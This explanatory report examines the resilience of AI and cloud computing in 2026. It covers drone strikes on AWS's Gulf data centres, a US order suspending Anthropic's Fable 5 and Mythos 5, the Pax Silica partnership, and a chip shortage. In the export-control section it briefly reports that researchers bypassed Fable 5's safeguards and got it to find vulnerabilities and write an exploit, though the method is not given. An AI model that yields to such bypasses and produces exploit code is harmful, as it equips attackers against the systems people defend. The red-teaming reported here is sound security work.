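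## The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres in 2026

Users whose data centre has just gone down can't wait for new chips. They need other running machines and a copy of their data. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, faced this problem in March 2026, when Iranian drones struck two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS groups its data centres into regions, and the UAE and Bahrain regions each had three availability zones to back each other up. In September, Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had kept only in the Bahrain region or in one of the UAE zones.

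### From the first strike to the September notice

At about 4:30 p.m. Dubai time on 1 March, "objects" struck Amazon's mec1-az2 zone and started a fire, according to the company's first account, quoted by 404 Media. The fire department shut off the power and the backup generators. For some hours the region coped as designed, with most services moving work away from the damaged zone and recovering, according to Amazon's log, copied by IsDown (2026). By the middle of the next day, mec1-az3 was also down and customers could not start new servers anywhere in the UAE region, TahawulTech reported.

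Amazon's data centres in Bahrain began having problems that morning. Amazon described them as a "localized power issue" in one zone and advised customers to use the other two, according to the log in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Early on 3 March (nearly 36 hours after the first disruption, by The Stack's count), Amazon confirmed that drones had hit two UAE sites directly and that another had landed close to the Bahrain site. The strikes had damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to suppress fires had damaged more equipment. Amazon now urged customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East.

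The delay mattered because the right response to an outage depends on its cause. Moving to the next zone makes sense after a local power fault but not during an air campaign. By the evening of 2 March, Amazon had recommended copying data out of Bahrain. But a customer who had followed only that morning's advice would have moved to a zone that later failed too.

Amazon stopped updating its public log on 3 March and wrote to affected customers directly. On 23 March, the software company Kong recorded new errors in Bahrain (*Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026). Amazon confirmed the next day that the conflict had disrupted its Bahrain region. CRN's *AWS Data Center ‘Disrupted’ By Drones In Middle East* attributes the disruption to drone activity, but w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) notes that nobody had confirmed a new strike, so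 the disruption may have been a continuation of the earlier damage.

On 30 April, Amazon announced that its UAE cloud region could not reliably support customers' applications and that recovery there and in Bahrain would take several months. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported 37 disrupted services in the UAE. In early September, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), from the database company MongoDB, still listed Bahrain as not operational.

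On 15 September, Amazon gave its final assessment in a notice quoted in CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. Amazon wrote that damage in Bahrain had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". In the UAE, it wrote off only mec1-az2 and continued work on the other two zones. One of these, mec1-az1, had run normally in early March, so all three UAE zones were eventually affected. Amazon said it was replacing the infrastructure and would report on progress "in the coming months", but gave no date for reopening. It has not disclosed how many customers lost data or how much they lost.

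### Why three zones were not enough

Availability zones protect customers against a fire, flood or power fault at one site. The zones in a region all lie within 100 kilometres of each other, according to Fortune (2026). This lets them exchange data quickly enough to keep several copies synchronised, but it also puts every copy within range of the same attacker.

Many databases keep a copy in each of three zones and accept a change only after two copies have recorded it, so they keep working after losing one zone but stop accepting changes after losing two. Amazon's storage and database services had high error rates after the second UAE zone failed, and its engineers had to alter the storage software to run on what was left. By 3 March, customers could save new files more reliably but still had trouble retrieving old ones, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't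 coming back online soon*.

Capacity also limited how much work the surviving zones could take over. If three equally busy zones each run at no more than two-thirds of their capacity, any two can take over the work of the third. For one zone to take over the work of the other two, each would have to run at no more than one-third, and the operator would be paying for three times the hardware it used. Few customers would pay for that much spare capacity, and it would still not have kept Amazon's Bahrain data centres running.

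A second region nearby would not have been a safe backup either. Amazon reported trouble in Bahrain less than 18 hours after the first UAE strike, although the two regions are in different countries and several hundred kilometres apart.

### The arithmetic of common-cause failure

Backup plans often assume that sites fail independently. If each of two sites has a 5% chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing both is then 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or once in 400 years. Now let two of those five percentage points come from a war that would destroy both sites. If c is the chance of the war and a is each site's separate risk, the chance of losing both is:

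c + (1 − c) × a² = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.031² ≈ 2.1%

The separate risk is 3.1% rather than 3% because war and a local accident could happen in the same year. Each site is as safe as before, but the chance of losing both in a given year has risen more than eightfold, to about 1 in 48.

| Sites | Chance of losing all, with independent risks | Chance of losing all, with two points shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
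| Two | 0.25% | 2.1% |
| Three | 0.0125% | 2.0% |
| Two, plus one beyond the reach of the war | 0.0125% | 0.1% |

A third nearby site adds almost no protection, because the chance of losing every site can't fall below the chance of one event that takes out all the nearby sites. Putting the third site elsewhere cuts the risk of losing all three to about a twentieth. The remote site doesn't need to be especially safe. For an operator with one Gulf site, a backup in a place with unrelated risks is safer than a second Gulf site as long as the backup's yearly risk of loss is below about 42%.

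Under the shared risk, losing one site raises the other's chance of failing that year to 42%, compared with 5% if the risks were independent. A customer should therefore start leaving the region as soon as the first site fails. In the UAE, customers had less than a day to do this before the second site failed.

These percentages are invented, and there is too little history to estimate the real chance of an attack on a data centre. The calculation also treats any two losses in the same year as a joint failure. If each site took a month to rebuild, two independent failures would overlap only about one time in six, while a war can disable both sites at once. Assuming independence would then understate the chance of a joint failure by a factor of about 50.

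### What moving to another region requires

A customer leaving a damaged region first needs a copy of the data somewhere else. Sending one petabyte over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about nine days, so starting after the buildings catch fire is too late. A nightly backup avoids the wait but can miss up to a day of transactions. In the September notice, copied in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*, Amazon said most customers had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

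The new region also needs free machines. Finding enough ordinary servers was probably manageable. Amazon waived about $150 million in March charges, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). CRN puts AWS's revenue at $142 billion a year, so the waived charges were about 1.3% of a month's revenue. Revenue is only a rough measure of computing, but this suggests that the displaced work was small compared with Amazon's capacity elsewhere.

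The customer's software also has to run at the backup site. Another Amazon region offers mostly the same services, but a program will fail there if its passwords, encryption keys or network addresses depend on the damaged region. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, suggests keeping emergency systems with a different provider in Europe. That would also protect against an Amazon-wide failure, but the customer has to adapt its software to another company's databases and security settings and keep both versions up to date.

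Finally, the law has to allow the move. Many government agencies, banks and healthcare providers must keep their data inside their own country. Christian argues that these customers had to wait for repairs because they could not legally restore their services abroad, and expects that governments may eventually permit foreign backups. Christian names no institution that stayed offline for this reason, so it is hard to tell how common the problem was. Three large UAE banks reported outages, but one, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, blamed only a regional IT disruption.

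Several consumer businesses recovered within days, according to the business news publisher EnterpriseAM. They included the delivery apps Careem and Talabat, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and the investment platform Sarwa. Careem moved to other AWS regions overnight. EnterpriseAM restored its own website by switching regions and recovering material from its local systems, which the strikes could not reach. Press accounts give little detail on how well the companies had prepared, so it is unclear whether a less prepared customer could have recovered as quickly.

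### Who can order the move

Stark and Wilkie (2026) argue in *Sovereign 2.0* that governments have concentrated on where data is stored and neglected who can act when a region fails. Someone has to approve rerouting traffic, starting machines abroad, relaxing the usual security rules and giving a supplier emergency access. If those decisions belong to a foreign provider, or to nobody, a service can meet every rule on data location and still be unable to recover. They find that few existing certification schemes specify who makes these decisions. They recommend approving emergency moves in advance, keeping encryption keys under local control and rehearsing the recovery.

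Waiting for regulatory approval can account for most of an outage. If engineers can restore a bank's systems abroad in 6 hours but the regulator takes 3 days to allow it, the outage lasts 78 hours. The wait for permission makes up 92% of that time, so faster computers would barely shorten the outage.

Even so, the authority to decide quickly could not restore data that existed only in Bahrain. For that customer, the location of the copies mattered most, and a strict residency rule may have been why it had none abroad. Where the law permits it, keeping an encrypted copy in another country and its keys at home would largely reconcile local control with recovery. Stark and Wilkie make a design argument and did not study how customers recovered from the strikes. They also accept that local control adds cost and can slow the response if outside engineers have to wait for access.

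### What the strikes showed about AI hardware

The strikes mainly disrupted general cloud services such as rented servers, file storage and databases. IsDown's list of affected UAE services included SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running machine learning models, but Amazon has not said how many AI accelerators were in the damaged buildings. Tech Newsday cites internal reporting that one site lost 14 racks of servers, with damage to others, but the figure does not separate accelerators from ordinary processors. These reports therefore don't show how much AI compute was lost, if any.

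In the drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres, fire suppression, flooding and broken cooling spread the damage well beyond the point of impact. An AI data centre would be at least as sensitive to this kind of damage, because accelerators draw so much power and need so much cooling. Spare accelerators cannot restart a site that has no working transformers or chillers, so its owner also needs spares for those, and a safe building for all this equipment.

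AI work would also face a different obstacle in moving, because customers are already using nearly all the available accelerators. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Justin Copie, who heads an AWS partner company, on how scarce capacity for running AI models has become. Moving the data would be easier. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and crosses a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. A training checkpoint is larger, perhaps 14 terabytes, but still takes only about three hours, so a developer can easily keep current copies on several continents.

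The accelerators also have to be a make that the software supports, and they need enough memory. A model that fills the memory of eight accelerators won't fit on eight with less memory each.

Spreading work over more regions makes a reserve cheaper. If a developer divides its work equally among N regions, surviving the loss of any one requires spare capacity equal to 1/(N − 1) of the total work: 100% with two regions, 50% with three and 25% with five. Until they are needed, the spare machines can run work that is easy to interrupt. Spreading work suits a service that answers many separate requests, but a training job that fills a whole site needs another site of similar size, whose owner is probably using it.

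### Whether to build frontier AI data centres abroad

In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia to build data centres for frontier AI. In July, before the strikes, CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States continue such partnerships with security measures. These measures were meant to keep the two countries from overtaking the United States in computing, not to protect data centres from drones.

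The main argument for building abroad is that America may not be able to power enough accelerators at home. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), part of a project funded by Google's charitable arm, describes long waits for grid connections in some places, shortages of equipment and skilled labour, and growing local opposition. Gulf states offer cheap energy, quick permits and money. Foreign sites can also serve nearby users faster, and spreading computing across locations prevents a single attack or power failure from stopping all of it.

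One argument against putting data centres in the Gulf is that they are easy to hit, because they are large, hard to hide and dependent on exposed cooling and power equipment. Brookings doubts that reinforced walls, jamming and air defences can reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These would shield the accelerators but would still need to bring in electricity and release heat. A foreign site also gives the host government legal power and political leverage over its owner, and a government order can cut off access without any physical damage.

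Much of the disagreement depends on whether a foreign site adds computing or merely relocates it. If a developer can power 100,000 accelerators at home and installs another 25,000 in the Gulf, with a 10% yearly chance of losing them, it would lose an average of 2,500 a year. That is a modest loss compared with the 25,000 it could not otherwise run. If it could power those 25,000 at home with a 1% yearly risk, sending them abroad would raise the average loss from 250 to 2,500 a year and add no capacity. Brookings notes that the United States still connects new sites to power faster than most countries, which weakens the claim that developers have to go abroad.

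An average also understates the danger from an attacker who chooses targets. Haranas reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. A site training the most advanced American models would be a more tempting target than a regional cloud service, so past attacks on ordinary data centres are a poor guide to its risk. Defense.info argues that mixing military and commercial work in one building makes the whole building a liability, and that this weakness is more concentrated near the Pentagon. That is a good reason to disperse American sites too, but those near Washington are much farther from Iran's launchers.

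Another option is to build with democratic allies. A Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) proposes this and calls for allies to approve each other's infrastructure investments faster. This could reduce the political risk, but sites in allied countries may still be within range of attack, as South Korea is from North Korean missiles.

After the strikes, Pure Data Centre Group paused its planned Middle East investments, while Amazon intends to rebuild. Brookings recommends deciding case by case which work belongs in which country. Running a finished model for local users is easier to justify, because the developer can keep a copy elsewhere and serve those users from another continent, though more slowly. The owner still has to guard against theft, and Lawfare warns that American regulators have few tools for securing data centres overseas. A large training run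 is harder to justify in an exposed place because, even if its checkpoints survive the loss of the site, the work stops until the developer finds another cluster big enough to continue.

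## Access through partners: the 2026 US model restriction and Pax Silica

In June 2026, customers of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, lost access to its two newest models in every region at once because the US government had restricted who could use them. No data centre had failed. Amazon's customers in the Gulf could escape the drone attacks by moving to another region, but Anthropic's customers could not regain access that way.

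Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

### What the government ordered and how access returned

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but left its older models running.

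The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, but lawyers and journalists have described it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company. The department relied on its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence services. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared such services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The licence requirement nevertheless applied to foreigners from every country, including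 US allies.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Customers with access |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | General customers for Fable 5, a small group for Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce imposed the licence requirement | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted "trusted partners" for Mythos 5 | Approved US institutions, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the requirement for both models | The same institutions |
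| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms | General customers worldwide |

The 26 June exemption for trusted partners covered more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It applied to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, and Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption therefore restored access to Mythos 5 for a Canadian engineer at a listed American company, but not for a Canadian company.

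Fable 5 returned to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform soon after 1 July, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports. To have the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model came back with a new filter that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the technique that had alarmed the government, but the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

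The two sides disagree about whether the shutdown was necessary. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, compared the result to a working cyberweapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit, but the company ran that test itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether other models had the same capability and what criteria it had applied (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

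Customers had no notice of the order. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that some businesses had to stop mid-task, and CEPA argues that the order hurt the people who defend computer systems. The damage was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few customers could have come to depend on it. The same order against a model that banks and hospitals had used for a year would be far more disruptive.

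The government's legal power to repeat the order is uncertain. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order, arguing that it exceeded the law.

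### Why several clouds did not help

Customers could get Fable 5 from Anthropic or through AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and GitHub. AWS offered it from Virginia and Stockholm. About four hours after the order arrived, Amazon announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to Pingoru's copy of the notice. GitHub (2026) suspended the model in its Copilot coding assistant the same day, and companies that had arranged access through three clouds lost it on all three.

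The clouds have separate buildings, power supplies and staff, but all of them needed Anthropic's permission to offer the model. This gave them a shared vulnerability, much as Amazon's two Gulf regions were exposed to the same war. A second cloud is a good backup when the first one fails, but different kinds of order require different backups.

| Who has to stop supplying | What customers lose | A backup that still works |
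|---|---|---|
| A model developer | Its model, on every cloud | Another developer's model, or one the customer has downloaded |
| A cloud company | Everything it hosts | The same model on another cloud |
| All American AI and cloud companies | Their models and rented accelerators | A downloaded model on hardware with a non-American operator |
| A chip designer | New accelerators, and possibly software updates | Accelerators already in service |

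The June order removed access to Fable 5 but did not reduce computing capacity. The accelerators that had run the model were free for other work, and customers could switch immediately to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8.

Using a second American developer gives only partial protection. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. For the last few days of June, customers outside the approved groups could use neither company's newest model, though OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available.

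A developer cannot remotely switch off a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are on the customer's machines. However, the customer must supply the hardware and accept lower performance. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. The assessors had turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so the gap is probably smaller between the versions ordinary customers can use.

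Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 standard H100s, and running the model would take more. An organisation that plans to fall back on such a model therefore needs a compute reserve to run it. The organisation also depends on China for newer versions. Beijing could restrict future releases, although copies already downloaded would keep working.

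### The earlier attempt to rank countries

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which set how much American AI technology each country could receive. Suppliers could send advanced chips to 18 close allies without a licence. Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* lists Canada, France, Germany and Japan among them. Most other countries faced licences and national quotas, according to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025), and countries under US arms embargoes could get almost nothing. The framework also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers keep the weights private.

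The UAE, India and Singapore, all in the middle group, objected to having to stay at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Woodward and Rogoyski call this a rescission, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing the rule.

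The framework was unpopular, but it would have given each government a published rank and a quota to plan around. In June 2026 the closest allies had no such rank, and their citizens lost access on the same terms as everyone else. Even the top rank, however, would only have given an ally permission to buy accelerators, and other customers could already have ordered all of the next year's supply.

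### What Pax Silica members have agreed

Pax Silica is a US-led partnership on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*. The Atlantic Council counts eleven original signatories, but the Hudson Institute describes Qatar and the UAE as the eighth and ninth to join, which supports ITIF's count of seven. The EU signed on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August there were 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI. As of April, Taiwan was a partner but had not signed the declaration.

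The EU joined Pax Silica while its citizens were still cut off from Fable 5. In The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, a State Department official said that promoting and protecting American technology were compatible aims. Founding members had no better access than the newcomers. Semafor reports that US officials had worried about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

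Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. When journalists asked in December 2025 what signatories would have to do, Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, mentioned sharing information but gave few other details, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) treats the EU's signature as a serious commitment and objects that it came without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment. A political commitment can influence later policy, but a government short of accelerators could not use the declaration to make a supplier deliver. None of these accounts mentions a promise of chips or computing to a member in an emergency.

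The projects that followed do not fill this gap. At the June summit, Helberg announced Pax Pass, which is meant to speed AI goods through Panama using advance approval, cargo checks and AI risk assessment. It helps only with goods a seller has already agreed to ship. Saving a week in transit would also be a small gain when an accelerator takes months to make.

Signatories also get "concierge" help with buying American AI products. This loosely connects Pax Silica to the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department runs to sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad. The Atlantic Council notes that foreign companies appear unable to join the groups of firms that offer the packages. In February 2026 a White House official announced a National Champions Initiative to bring in companies from partner countries, but the department's March guidance did not mention it.

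A complete package could improve continuity by putting accelerators inside the buyer's country, where they would keep working if a cable were cut or a foreign site were lost. It would offer little protection against a US decision to restrict access, because the US government has authority over the supplier of every layer, from the chip to the model.

### How oil importers made a binding promise

Oil-importing countries have a much stronger agreement. After Arab producers cut supplies in 1973, a group of importers signed a treaty that created the International Energy Agency. Each member that is a net importer must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports. If the group loses 7% of its supply, every member must cut consumption by 7%, and the members share the available oil by a formula that takes their stocks into account. At a loss of 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. A single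 member that loses more than 7% absorbs the first 7% itself and can claim the rest from the others. Once the agency's staff find that supply has fallen far enough, sharing begins unless a special majority of members votes against it.

The same rule would be easy to write for computing. Suppose five partners each have 100 units and one loses 20. That partner would absorb 7 and claim 13, and the other four would each give up 3.25. They could do this quickly by opening their machines to remote users, without shipping any hardware.

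In the treaty's first 50 years, members never activated the sharing formula. They preferred to release oil from their stocks together, as they did in 1991, 2005, 2011 and 2022. Those releases depended on stocks that the treaty obliged members to keep. Pax Silica has no comparable duty to hold accelerators or spare capacity.

A sharing duty would also work less well for AI because the largest seller leads Pax Silica, whereas the oil treaty united buyers against a cut by sellers who were mostly outside it. A promise that Washington could suspend on national security grounds would not have restored access to Fable 5. The duty would be more useful after a fire or an attack at one member's site. In a long halt in chip supplies from Taiwan, all the partners would be short of new chips, so sharing could spread the loss more fairly but not reduce it.

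Weaker agreements can still be more specific than Pax Silica. The *FITP Declaration on Supply Chain Resilience*, from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, is expressly non-binding, but it calls for each participant to name a contact point and to speed essential goods through its ports during a disruption. The International Energy Agency's critical minerals programme supports members that choose to build stockpiles and organises regular emergency exercises, according to a document from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Pax Silica's members could copy either arrangement without negotiating a treaty.

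### Location, ownership and control

Many governments hope to reduce their dependence by having data centres built at home. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested how much control this brings by recording who operates 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. The projects represent about $360 billion of investment, which the researchers use as a rough measure of computing capacity.

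| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects, but they run the expensive ones. In 26 countries, American companies account for all the investment that Richardson and colleagues could link to an American or Chinese operator.

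The US share of investment could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the unidentified operators is American, to 84%, if all of them are. Where the operator is known, American companies account for 75% of the investment, both overall and in AI projects. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, so they miss the large projects announced since. The researchers also began by searching for "sovereign" computing projects, which may have led them to overlook ordinary commercial sites.

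Under international law, a government has authority over activity on its territory and over its own companies abroad, so two governments can give orders about the same data centre. When Fable 5 ran in Stockholm, Sweden had authority over the building, while the United States had authority over Amazon, which ran the cloud, and Anthropic, which controlled the model. Sweden could have stopped the service by closing the building but had no practical way to turn the model back on.

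Having AI accelerators on its territory does not mean a government owns them or can run them. If it has only leased space to a foreign cloud company, it may be left with an empty data hall when the company leaves. A government that owns its accelerators still needs trained staff, software that works without the foreign operator's systems, and a model that nobody can withdraw. A contract can prepare for the operator's departure by requiring it to train local engineers and to hand over passwords and documentation when it leaves.

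### The case for allies and the case for national capacity

No country can easily build the whole AI supply chain. Japan and South Korea contribute chip manufacturing to Pax Silica, Australia minerals, Britain and Israel chip design, and the Gulf states energy and money. At least three members have committed money through their sovereign wealth funds. Working with these partners lets a country specialise, and lets several share the cost of a factory or data centre that none would finance alone.

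Scale is an even stronger argument for alliance in training frontier models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If a country matched the leaders' spending once and then kept its budget constant, after three years it would be spending one-eighth as much as they did at the lower rate, and about one-43rd at the higher. Running a finished model is much cheaper, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries seek control over that step instead. They also suggest pooling capacity with neighbours and negotiating guarantees of access with the countries that produce the models.

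The argument for national capacity is that a partner can withdraw permission. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. European countries built their own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because the possibility of a cut-off was enough to justify the expense.

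Whether a national backup is worth its cost depends on how often access fails and how much each lost day matters. An 18-day interruption is about 5% of a year, so if one happened every year, a backup would pay for itself if a day without access cost about 20 times as much as a day of keeping the backup. With one interruption every five years, a lost day would have to cost about 100 times as much. A hospital's diagnostic system or a power grid's security team might meet that test, but most office work would not. The calculation assumes access returns within weeks. A country that expects a lasting ban should be willing to pay far more.

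A backup has some value even if nobody uses it, because a government that can run its essential services without American models is harder to pressure and has a better chance of negotiating good terms for the models it rents.

### How diversified the partners are

Partners spread across many countries can still depend on the same few suppliers, a concentration that the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures. The first row of the table assumes 25 partners with equal amounts of computing. The other two rows use the 75% American share among known operators and TSMC's share of roughly 90% of the most advanced chips. Those two scores are minimums because they count only the largest supplier.

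| How to count the suppliers | Largest share | Concentration score |
|---|---|---|
| By the country where the computing is located | 4% | 400 |
| By the nationality of the operator | 75% | At least 5,600 |
| By the maker of the logic dies | 90% | At least 8,100 |

The last two scores are far above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. The partners are well protected against a fire, a local grid failure or an attack on one country, provided the other sites can take over the work. They have much less protection against a US government order and almost none against a long halt at TSMC. Because Nvidia has a large share of accelerators, a security flaw or a bad software update could also affect every partner that uses its chips. A country could reduce that risk with Google's or Amazon's chips, but both companies are American.

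Some partners have leverage of their own. South Korean companies make more than four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML has a lithography monopoly. The United States would harm its own AI industry if it provoked either country into stopping supplies. But a cutoff would take effect slowly. A halt in Korean memory supplies would take about two months to reduce deliveries of finished accelerators, whereas Anthropic's models disappeared from Amazon's cloud within hours. South Korea's chipmakers would also lose their best customers, so the threat is more credible in a long dispute than in a sudden crisis.

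Approving trusted partners in advance could make their access more dependable without new hardware. The Commerce Department took two weeks to approve its list of trusted partners in June. If it had already approved hospitals, grid operators and security agencies in allied countries, Anthropic could have kept them connected from the first day, because a company can recognise an organisation's account even when it cannot check each user's nationality. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a standard way to assess such risks and proportionate remedies for them. One such remedy might be to restrict only cybersecurity requests. Washington could still cancel the list, and if Taiwan's factories stopped, partners would have to rely on the accelerators they already had.

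## The 2026 chip shortage and the decision to keep old hardware

In 2026, chipmakers could not meet the demand for new accelerators, so even users with every permission they needed often had to keep using the ones they had. No blockade or export ban caused this shortage. It raised rental prices for old chips and led some operators to postpone retiring old machines.

### Why the factories fell behind

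In 2024 and 2025, AI companies were more often short of electricity than of chips, according to CNAS. That changed in 2026 because TSMC and the main memory makers had spent less on factories and equipment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT came out in late 2022. A new factory takes years to build, so the lower spending limited how many chips the industry could make in 2026.

The chipmakers had reasons to be cautious. They had recently expanded to fill the inflated orders of 2021 and then lost money when customers cancelled. Repeated gluts had cut the number of significant memory producers from over 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real.

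By November 2025, Wei put demand for TSMC's advanced chips at about three times what the company could make. Its three-nanometre lines went from around 70% of capacity early that year to near or above 100% by the end, partly because TSMC was delaying maintenance. Customers have since booked its two-nanometre capacity through 2028 and the whole output of an Arizona plant that TSMC had not yet started building.

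Memory was just as scarce. High-bandwidth memory needs many more wafers than ordinary memory, so every accelerator leaves less memory for phones, laptops and ordinary servers. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the investment bank Jefferies expected prices to rise another 40% to 50% in the third quarter and 30% to 40% in the fourth, which would make memory about twice as expensive at the end of the year as in the spring.

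The computing capacity of the accelerators delivered each quarter grew about 2.5-fold a year throughout the shortage, but demand grew faster. Operators could therefore still get new hardware by waiting or paying more, which would not be true if TSMC's factories stopped.

Forecasts of when the shortage will end vary widely. Wei said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027, while the head of SK Hynix said the memory shortage could last until 2030. Suppliers know their own building plans best, but they also benefit when customers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts.

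### What happened to the price of old chips

Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour at its peak but about $2.10 in mid-December 2025, according to *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the price on the trading platform Ornn had risen 22% in a month to $3.28 by 7 September 2026. In mid-October, one index of actual transactions was $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

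These figures come from different indices, so small differences between them mean little. Even the lowest autumn figure is 30% above the December 2025 price, although the H100 had been on sale for about four years. That figure is only about a third of the peak. CNAS wrote in May that the H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier, which can be true only of some contracts or dates.

Newer chips also became more expensive to rent. The B200 rented for about $4.40 an hour in January and for $6.75 on Ornn in September. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts it at $9.52 in late November, when H100 prices were rising again. Customers who could not get or afford the newest chips rented older ones, so owners of older chips had a reason to keep them.

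### Meta's seventh year

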